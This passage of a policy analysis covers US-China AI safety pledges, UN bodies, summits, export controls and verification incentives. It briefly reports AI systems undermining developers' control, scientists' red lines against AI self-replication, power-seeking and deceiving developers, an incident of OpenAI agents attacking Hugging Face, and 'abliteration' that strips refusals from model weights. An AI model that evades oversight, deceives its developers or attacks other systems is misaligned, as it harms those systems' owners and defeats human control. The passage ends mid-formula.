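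CnAISDA could open its list to foreign companies, but few American developers are likely to sign under a body whose members include an organisation on the US Entity List. It would probably do better to keep its own list for Chinese companies and agree the wording with a foreign partner that collects signatures elsewhere. Singapore's work with BAAI suggests that such a partner might exist, at least for a commitment on testing.

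## The United Nations and third countries as neutral hosts

If Chinese and foreign lists of AI safety commitments are to contain the same promises, someone acceptable to both sides would ideally write the text. The usual suggestions are the United Nations and countries such as Singapore. But a host is neutral only if China and the United States both accept it. Since early 2025 the American government has been harder to satisfy than the Chinese one, yet people who recommend a neutral forum often think mainly about what would suit Alibaba or DeepSeek.

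A government can object to a meeting's host or to the host's aims. Organisers can move the discussion if Washington thinks Geneva is the wrong place to discuss AI safety, but they will have to change the text if it opposes international governance of AI in general.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, which companies, researchers and campaigners also attend.

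The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025), requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

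The resolution asks for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" (quoted in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, which found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The co-chairs followed the resolution's wording strictly and declined to recommend any policies, saying that doing so would politicise their evidence. The panel could therefore help Chinese and American developers agree on which test results are dangerous, but it could not ask them to stop when they get such a result.

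The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. More than 1,000 organisations took part, including some from industry. Companies could speak, but the organisers did not give them a document to sign.

The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. The agenda included a session on safe and trustworthy AI, but the four areas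 do not include severe risks from frontier models.

This probably reflects what most governments want from the UN. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and govern AI, while most of the other groups put safety first. A text that needs the support of 163 governments is therefore likely to cover training and computing power at length, and to include only general language about when a developer should hold back a model.

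China is comfortable with that emphasis. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, China's representative urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and in Geneva, Ambassador Jia Guide spoke on closing the gaps in access, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). Beijing's support for the UN is good evidence that it accepts the UN as a host, but weaker evidence that it would want Chinese companies to make demanding safety commitments there.

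The UN could still ask companies for promises. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at Geneva, and someone could propose a pledge on frontier models at the next session. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the dates of that session as 3–4 May 2027, in New York, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and from South Korea. Follow-up would be difficult, because participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more meeting. A pledge with annual reports would need another forum.

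The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, may be a better host. It held its AI for Good summit in Geneva in the same week as the Dialogue. CAICT, which has taken part in every Chinese-hosted pledge, launched an initiative there inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating large models. The ITU also has a new commission that brings heads of state together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and none of the executives Tanner and colleagues name works for a Chinese company. Still, the ITU already deals with CAICT and several American developers, which would help anyone trying to organise a modest commitment on testing.

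### American opposition to global governance

The United States let the General Assembly create the panel and the Dialogue by consensus, then opposed both. In February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports a vote of 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American representative called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

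That sounds like an objection to the host, but other American statements go further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi the same month. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he said there that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. India hosted the summit, so his objection had nothing to do with the UN's mandate.

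Kratsios took the same position in September, when France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes him as saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". China called for shared global governance at the same meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

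The UN itself has changed little since 2024, when China and the United States each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, but the American administration has changed. By the strict definition, the UN is therefore not currently a neutral forum for governing AI, although China and most of the world accept it. A third country would not become neutral for this purpose just by being friendlier to Washington.

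The American refusal is not a complete boycott, however. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke in Geneva about adoption and economic growth. American companies have been more involved than their government. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Microsoft and Meta took part when the UN launched the Dialogue, while the United States was absent.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face briefed the Security Council in September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to verify that others were keeping their commitments.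 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do. Xinhua names no Chinese company among the briefers. It would have been useful to hear whether DeepSeek or Alibaba would accept the same tests.

So an American developer may be willing to sign a pledge at the UN even if its government isn't. It would have to consider the political risk at home, just as a Chinese company does when it signs a British text. For a UN-hosted pledge, that risk is now probably larger for OpenAI than for Alibaba.

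### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He was speaking in Bridgetown at the close of a special AI safety summit that Barbados hosted. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent and credible oversight, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

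Barbados is closer to a neutral host than France or India. It has no frontier developer to protect and did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. But the summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

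A framework of this kind would be an agreement among governments, but it could help with company commitments by supplying, for example, a definition of a serious incident or a standard test that developers in both countries could promise to use. The deadline is very tight, and Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor would have to lead the work. The American government has also said repeatedly that it doesn't want a framework. Other governments could go ahead without Washington or look for something narrow enough for it to accept. Amodei's proposal on biological weapons seems a better place to start than a general system of oversight.

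### How the two governments responded to four summits

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park are a rough test of how much the host matters to governments, because both the hosts and the texts changed.

| Summit | Hosts | Main government text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Shared concern about frontier AI risks | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Safety, including thresholds for severe risks | Did not sign | Signed |
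| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Benefits, access and trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed |

China signed the declaration at the British-hosted Bletchley summit in 2023 but declined to sign the ministers' statement six months later at Seoul, which Britain co-hosted. The governments at Bletchley recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to keep talking. The ministers at Seoul also discussed identifying thresholds beyond which risks would be severe without safeguards, which was a step towards saying when a developer should stop. China has not clearly explained why it didn't sign. It may have disliked the thresholds or the other signatories, since nearly all the countries behind the separate leaders' declaration were American allies. The ministers' statement had a wider group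 of supporters, so it is the fairer test of China's willingness to sign.

The positions reversed at Paris, where China and dozens of other countries signed the statement. The United States and Britain refused, though neither objected to France as host. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

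India helped host the last two summits, in Paris and New Delhi. The United States refused to endorse the Paris text but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, even though Kratsios had rejected global governance while he was there. The declaration was easy to endorse. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that experts criticised it for offering voluntary, non-binding initiatives instead of concrete pledges.

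Each government therefore gave different answers to summits that shared a host, and in each case the text explains the difference better than the host does. The American government changed between Seoul and Paris, so only the last two rows are directly comparable for the United States. China's relations with Washington and London also changed during these years. These results show no effect from the host, but four summits are too few to rule out a small one.

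The results are also discouraging for anyone who wants a strict text. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, where governments promised little. The Seoul text came closest to a red line, and China did not sign it. A neutral host can get both countries to sign a vague text, as India did, but Britain also managed this in 2023.

### The Paris Call

France tried again, this time with companies, at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that about 50 people joined by video, including Altman, Amodei and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Neither the United States nor China signed the call.

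No Chinese company is on the published lists either. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian government's list, reproduced in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, adds a tenth, Sakana AI of Japan. The Canadian list has six governments, and the Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

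None of the eight leading Chinese developers signed, compared with two for the Seoul Commitments and seven for the AIIA's. This comparison is limited because France did not publish a list of the companies it invited. If it invited none from China, the lack of Chinese signatories does not show whether they were willing to sign.

The content of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) probably did not deter them. It cites the Seoul Commitments as part of its groundwork but does not repeat their thresholds. Developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate. They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. The text sets no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak.

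The two clauses that might have worried a Chinese company are not very threatening. In the first, signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. For a Chinese developer, these would naturally be Chinese authorities. In the second, developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. This risk matters a great deal for open-weight models, but developers only have to acknowledge it, and the clause includes praise for the benefits of open release. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish model weights themselves, both signed.

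If the terms don't explain why no Chinese companies signed, the possible reasons are that they weren't invited, that Beijing didn't approve, or that France was the host. France is an American ally, as are most of the other governments that signed. Google and Meta did not sign either, so a developer can also have its own reasons to stay away.

The American signatures are more informative. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed even though the American government did not, and a member of its cabinet took part in the discussion. Zhipu did much the same at Seoul in 2024. So a host may not need both governments to endorse a company pledge, as long as neither actively discourages its companies from signing. That is a lower standard than the strict test of neutrality, and some third countries might be able to meet it now.

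The Paris Call is still open to new signatories. France could send each of the eight Chinese developers an invitation, with a translation, and record the replies. If MiniMax and Zhipu signed again and Alibaba and Tencent again did not, that would suggest a lasting difference between the start-ups and the large internet companies. If none signed, it would be hard to blame the terms, which are mild.

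### APEC in Shenzhen

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 member economies, including China and the United States. Its members take turns as host, and its agreements are voluntary and need consensus. China chaired APEC in 2026, with the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November, so the United States could take part in a Chinese-hosted event as a member without joining a Chinese-led organisation.

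China hosted APEC that year, so the forum was not strictly neutral. But Washington had accepted the rotating chair long before AI became an issue, and the chair passes to another member each year. This arrangement may be more valuable than a host with no ties to either side. An American company that would hesitate to attend WAIC can go to an APEC meeting in China as part of a process its own government belongs to.

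APEC has already produced a text on AI that both governments accepted. At the 2025 meeting in South Korea, members agreed on an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030, mainly about adoption, skills and infrastructure. President Trump left before the leaders' session, while Xi used the meeting to promote WAICO, as Tanner and colleagues point out. Like the New Delhi declaration, the initiative contains no limits on frontier models.

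In July 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) hosted APEC's digital and AI ministers, and its internet regulator (the CAC) hosted an AI forum the next day. A pledge developed through these meetings would reach both agencies early, while one drafted by the Foreign Ministry might not.

Companies can also work through APEC's Business Advisory Council, to which each member appoints up to three business people. The council advises governments and has no role in collecting safety commitments, but it could put forward a draft written jointly by Chinese and American executives. If the draft needed the governments' approval, the requirement for consensus would limit its ambition. Governments might agree to a common form for reporting AI incidents, but almost certainly not to a promise to withhold a model, as long as the United States objects to anything that resembles global governance.

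### What scientists have agreed

Scientists have been much bolder than governments or companies. The International Dialogues on AI Safety first met in England in October 2023 and have since brought Chinese and Western researchers together in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting, in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its developers about its behaviour.

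The participants met in Shanghai in July 2025 and released a statement on the 25th, the day before WAIC opened. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao. They warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control. They asked developers to evaluate models thoroughly before release, have outsiders check them, and provide a convincing argument that each model is safe. They also asked governments to agree on verifiable global red lines.

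The next day, in the same city, CnAISDA presented its framework for companies, which contained no red line or promise to stop. Both texts had Chinese hosts, and Tsinghua researchers were prominent in both. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers, and the host cannot explain the difference. CnAISDA was asking businesses to make promises, whereas the scientists were recommending what others should do.

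A scientist risks little by signing a red line. Yao has no model to withdraw and no investors to answer to. His government may disapprove of the text, but nobody can accuse him of breaking it. A company that signs the same text may one day have to give up a finished model. Scientists can also leave the level of a red line open, because agreeing that one should exist is an achievement in itself, but a developer needs to know the exact threshold, or at least how it will be tested.

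The Singapore Consensus avoided even this difficulty by dealing only with research. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They sorted priorities for safety research into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. The document also identifies areas where rivals would benefit from sharing what they learn, as competing aircraft makers do with safety information.

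Singapore was a convincing neutral host at the time. It had good relations with both governments, and the meeting didn't require anyone to give up an advantage. Signing the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026 may have made Singapore less convincing to Beijing, though this would probably harm a research meeting less than a pledge.

No company appears to have turned any of these scientific texts into a promise. The closest case is the Seoul Commitments, which came two months after the Beijing statement and also hold that there are risks a developer must not accept. But the Seoul Commitments let each company set its own thresholds, whereas the scientists named specific behaviours that should be off limits for everyone.

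An organiser could try to turn one of the scientists' red lines into a commitment by developers. The ban on helping to design weapons of mass destruction is the obvious choice, because Amodei proposed something close to it at the Security Council, Chinese and Western scientists have both signed it, and a company can test a model for it before release. The organiser could ask Chinese and American developers to make the same one-sentence commitment, naming the test and saying what happens if a model fails. Singapore or the ITU could collect the replies, and companies could respond without the Chinese or American government having to endorse a system of global governance.

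## Equal obligations for Chinese and American developers

People who ask for equal obligations for Chinese and foreign developers don't always specify what should be equal. It could be the wording, so that every company signs the same text; the burden, so that keeping the promise takes about the same share of each company's resources; or the verification, so that outsiders are as likely to notice one company breaking the promise as another. A one-sentence promise about weapons of mass destruction, for example, could have identical wording in Chinese and English and still be far more burdensome for one developer than another.

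A pledge that sets the same requirement for every company can burden some more than others. Suppose a pledge requires 10,000 hours of chip time to test each new model. A company with a million hours available would use 1% of them, while a company with 50,000 would use 20%. Organisers could ask each company for 1% instead, but the smaller one would then test for only 500 hours, even though having fewer chips doesn't make its model less dangerous. To keep both the safety standard and the equal burden, someone would have to design tests that need less chip time or lend the smaller company computing time.

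The Seoul Commitments have the same wording for all 20 signatories, but they do nothing to equalise the burden or the checking.

### Why a promise depends on the rival

In this hypothetical case, a Chinese and an American developer have each finished a model that carries some risk to the public. Each can hold its model back or release it. Each cell of the table shows the Chinese developer's payoff first and the American's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better for the developer.

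| | American holds back | American releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Chinese releases** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the American developer holds back, the Chinese developer gets 8 by releasing and 6 by holding back. If the American developer releases, the Chinese developer gets 3 by releasing and 1 by holding back. The American developer faces the same choice, so both release and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 6 each they would get if both held back.

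A promise changes this only if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose a developer caught breaking its promise loses 4 through cancelled contracts and trouble with regulators. If outsiders catch 25% of violations, the expected penalty is 1, and a developer whose rival holds back still gets 7 by cheating. If they catch 75%, the expected penalty is 3 and cheating brings only 5, so the developer does better by keeping its word. With these numbers, keeping the promise is the better choice only if the chance of detection exceeds 50%.

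The chance of being caught breaking the promise has to exceed 50% for both companies. If outsiders would probably catch the American developer but not the Chinese one, the American developer would keep the promise and the Chinese developer would break it. The American developer would then get a payoff of 1, when it could have had 3 without any pledge, so it refuses to sign. If outsiders would probably catch only the Chinese developer, it refuses for the same reason.

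Moving the pledge to Shanghai does not solve this. The Chinese developer might earn an extra point of official goodwill by signing there, but it would receive that point whether or not it kept the promise. Without a penalty, it would still do better by releasing the model, scoring 9 rather than 7 if the American developer held back and 4 rather than 2 if it didn't. The new host might therefore get a signature, but it wouldn't prevent the release unless it also made violations easier to detect or penalized them.

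Not every safety promise has this structure. If release also exposed the developer to an expected loss of 3, from lawsuits or a disaster at home, it would choose not to release whatever its rival did. Promises about biological weapons may fit this case, since a pandemic would reach the developer's own staff and customers. A promise to slow progress in general is closer to the situation in the table, because most of the cost of keeping it is business lost to a rival.

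### Computing power and open models

Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones, so the same tests usually take up a larger share of it. McGuire estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. Chinese companies can use more than that because they also buy and rent foreign chips. At WAIC 2026, practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best international ones, and that training frontier models still relied largely on advanced Nvidia hardware in other countries.

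AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department also placed new limits on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200.

Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power, because labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and labs that treat safety mainly as compliance would probably use most of the extra chips to train better models. The shortage is a good reason to help with the cost of testing, but it gives less reason to expect that more chips would lead to more tests.

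Open release creates a different inequality. If every developer promised to withdraw any model that turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could do so by switching off its own servers, but DeepSeek could not recall published weights. To achieve the same effect, DeepSeek would have to test more before release and sometimes keep the weights private. That could be expensive, because customers abroad provide a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue and open models help to attract them.

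Commitments about open-weight models are easier to verify because anyone can download and test the models without asking the developer, while outsiders can examine a closed model only as far as its developer allows. An American signatory with closed models could therefore check a Chinese rival's open-weight models more easily than the rival could check the American ones. Neither could see much of what the other was training or using internally, so a promise about release is easier to verify than one about development.

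The difference may shrink. Graylin cites July 2026 reports by Reuters and the Financial Times that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. But leaders of Chinese labs told him they had felt no pressure to close their weights.

### Different rules at home

A shared pledge would add to two very different sets of domestic rules. Chinese developers must register generative AI services with the CAC and pass security assessments. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, according to the Asia Society. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI also have voluntary agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate their advanced models.

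Chinese companies have more compulsory duties than American companies, but many of these concern political content, and American companies do more testing for severe risks. Each side can therefore feel that the other is treated more leniently. A clause requiring every company to follow its own country's rules would impose very different obligations under the same wording.

Secrecy makes a common standard harder still. The American test for deciding which models need review is classified because publishing it could reveal what the government knows about cyberattacks, so Chinese developers would have to promise to meet a threshold they can't see. The Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department has also used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Such a ban would stop a Chinese evaluator from testing even a released product. Triolo finds little public evidence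 that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps China's most capable evaluator, has legal authority to demand models from other companies before release.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Seoul Commitments and a few weeks after it signed the AIIA's. The department said it did so because Zhipu's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. American suppliers now need a licence to send Zhipu goods or technology covered by the export rules.

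Zhipu, the first Chinese company to accept the Seoul commitments, has to keep them with worse access to American chips than the companies that signed with it. Triolo notes that Zhipu has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei hardware. The company can still build strong models, but engineers adapting software to unfamiliar chips have less time for other work, including safety tests.

Zhipu's case also suggests that a safety pledge gives a company little protection from Washington. The department's decision concerned military links, not model testing, so it doesn't show that the department ignored the pledge or punished Zhipu for it. But a Chinese executive who hoped that signing would win American goodwill would have learned to expect little. The listing evidently didn't deter every other company, since MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul signatories about three weeks later.

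BAAI, the Beijing research centre, went on the list in March 2025, also on military grounds. Its listing is a bigger problem for verification because BAAI evaluates models. If Chinese and American evaluators wanted to run the same unpublished tests, an American organisation might need a licence to send them to BAAI. Without one, the Chinese side would have to trust results it could not reproduce. Published tests avoid most of this difficulty, but developers can train their models to pass them.

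The request Graylin heard most often from Chinese contacts at WAIC 2026 was for Washington to remove companies from its sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Alibaba and Tencent were already lobbying against designations they considered unjustified. The contacts presented delisting as an easily understood sign of good faith that would require little of Washington. Huawei did not expect to come off the lists and was not part of the request. These are one visitor's conversations, not a survey, but the request is specific enough for negotiators to use.

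The case for delisting is that the United States could remove a few less sensitive companies, watch them, and relist them if necessary. The case against, as Graylin presents it, is that a delisted company would gain real capability while Washington got only goodwill. He favours a conditional pilot. Zhipu looks like an obvious candidate because of its record of signing safety commitments, but Washington would have to decide that its military concerns about the company no longer applied. Otherwise it would be overlooking an unrelated threat to reward a promise about safety tests.

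### What the two governments have agreed

Companies cannot remove export controls or inspect foreign rivals, so equal obligations depend partly on talks between their governments. The first official round, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly, according to two American accounts. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to describe shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, similarly describes two delegations that had come to discuss different things.

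The Asia Society puts more of the blame on the fact that neither side had a body with both technical skill and authority. Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the talks did not continue under the next American president.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The talks took four months to begin, although Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that Bessent expected them to start within four to eight weeks. It also reports that he wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists.

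On 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York as part of wider trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), but the talks did not cover chip export controls. Omitting them avoided a repeat of Geneva but left out the inequality that Chinese companies complain about most.

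Six days later, the two governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a further dialogue for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent hoped to agree on procedures for rogue agents and attacks by non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. As an example, he cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and he blamed OpenAI's management.

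A channel like this could help a little with verification. If a Chinese developer lost control of an agent, its American rivals might hear about it from their own government. But the company would first have to report the incident to the Chinese government. The two sides would also need to agree on which incidents to report. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) identifies this as the main unresolved dispute, with China unwilling to let one side define a serious threat for both. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

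It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session or published an agreement on testing. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next round as set for that month.

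The two governments also emphasised different results from Shenzhen. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. The Chinese account in Yicai's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

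None of this yet gives a company a reason to hold back a model. The governments have agreed to warn each other about accidents, which is useful, but they haven't agreed on which models are too dangerous to release or how either side would find out if the other released one.

### Chips for safety

If a shortage of chips makes safety promises more burdensome for Chinese developers, the United States could relax its export controls in return for stronger promises. Singer calls this bargain "chips for safety". It could in principle reduce the difference in burden between Chinese and American developers, and the United States could stop deliveries if Chinese companies broke their promises.

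Singer and McGuire still reject it. Chips supplied for testing models can just as easily train them, and the United States cannot take back chips it has already delivered. A Chinese developer could collect a year's supply, use it to improve its models, and then do less testing than it had promised. Smaller deliveries over a longer period would reduce that risk, but someone would still have to check the testing.

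McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, so they treat safety talks as a way to get technology. He cites the Geneva talks and China's long reluctance to accept arms control as evidence. He also thinks China is very unlikely to agree to limits that would stop it from catching up, that nobody could verify such an agreement, and that China would probably break it.

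His remedy is to tighten export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would keep to them because it feared getting caught. He still accepts a dialogue if it covers only safety.

The Geneva meeting is not very strong evidence of bad faith, since it was only one meeting and the delegations were poorly matched. Chinese officials have since accepted talks that excluded chips. Huxiu notes that they also went ahead with the September talks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, China has agreed to a principle on military AI that goes beyond nuclear weapons, which McGuire had thought unlikely. McGuire could fairly reply that China gives up nothing by agreeing to a principle nobody can check.

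McGuire is also too pessimistic about verifying released models. Outsiders can test Chinese open-weight models whether or not Beijing cooperates. He is probably right about unreleased models, because there is no agreed way to inspect them.

Some Chinese experts have similar doubts about the United States. People at WAIC told Graylin they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. According to Concordia AI's summary, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. Tighter export controls might increase China's need for an agreement but also make its officials less willing to trust one.

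The Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI risks. In this one case, pressure evidently didn't end the talks, but it didn't produce any limits on Chinese models either.

Chips may also be a weaker incentive than supporters of the bargain assume, since Beijing already blocks some purchases from Nvidia. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry.

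Singer prefers narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks. He thinks these have better prospects than in 2024 because Chinese researchers now do similar work. For example, Shanghai AI Laboratory has run such tests, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the results as similar to his own company's. The two sides could discuss how to organise red-teaming without sharing the biological knowledge or prompts that would make an attack easier. If that made good tests cheaper, it would reduce the burden on Chinese developers without giving them any chips.

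### The White House Accord and the Chinese pledges

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that resembles the AIIA's pledge in some ways. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the first deadlines.

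| | White House Accord | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six American companies | 17 Chinese companies at first, 22 by January 2026 |
| Official backing | The president | The industry ministry |
| Safety teams | An internal team by 31 December 2026 | A designated leader and specialised teams |
| Outside checks | An external auditor by 31 December 2026 | No defined role |
| Minimum standard | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | "Realistic" baselines, which companies choose themselves |

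The Chinese signatories promised safety teams almost two years before the American companies received a deadline for theirs. A joint text could require such teams now, and nobody would have to give up much. In both countries, companies made the promise to a government that can reward or punish them in many other ways, so an American company's signature is no better evidence of enthusiasm than a Chinese company's.

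The important difference is whether a company has an outside auditor, which raises the chance in the payoff table that someone notices a broken promise. If only the American companies hire one, they will be watched more closely than their Chinese rivals and may become less willing to add demanding promises later. Chinese companies could reasonably object to an American auditor, which might learn their commercial secrets or answer to a government that puts Chinese companies on restriction lists.

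CAICT could ask AIIA signatories to hire Chinese auditors by a fixed date, and could publish a list of what the auditors must check. This would not make the two systems equal, because an auditor who is independent of the company may not be independent of the ministry. American companies might also struggle to convince anyone in Beijing that their auditors would report a problem the White House wanted to keep quiet. But if both sides published their lists of checks, each could see how much the other was asking of its companies.

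### A common limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more ambitious duty, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

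Perplexity depends on the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

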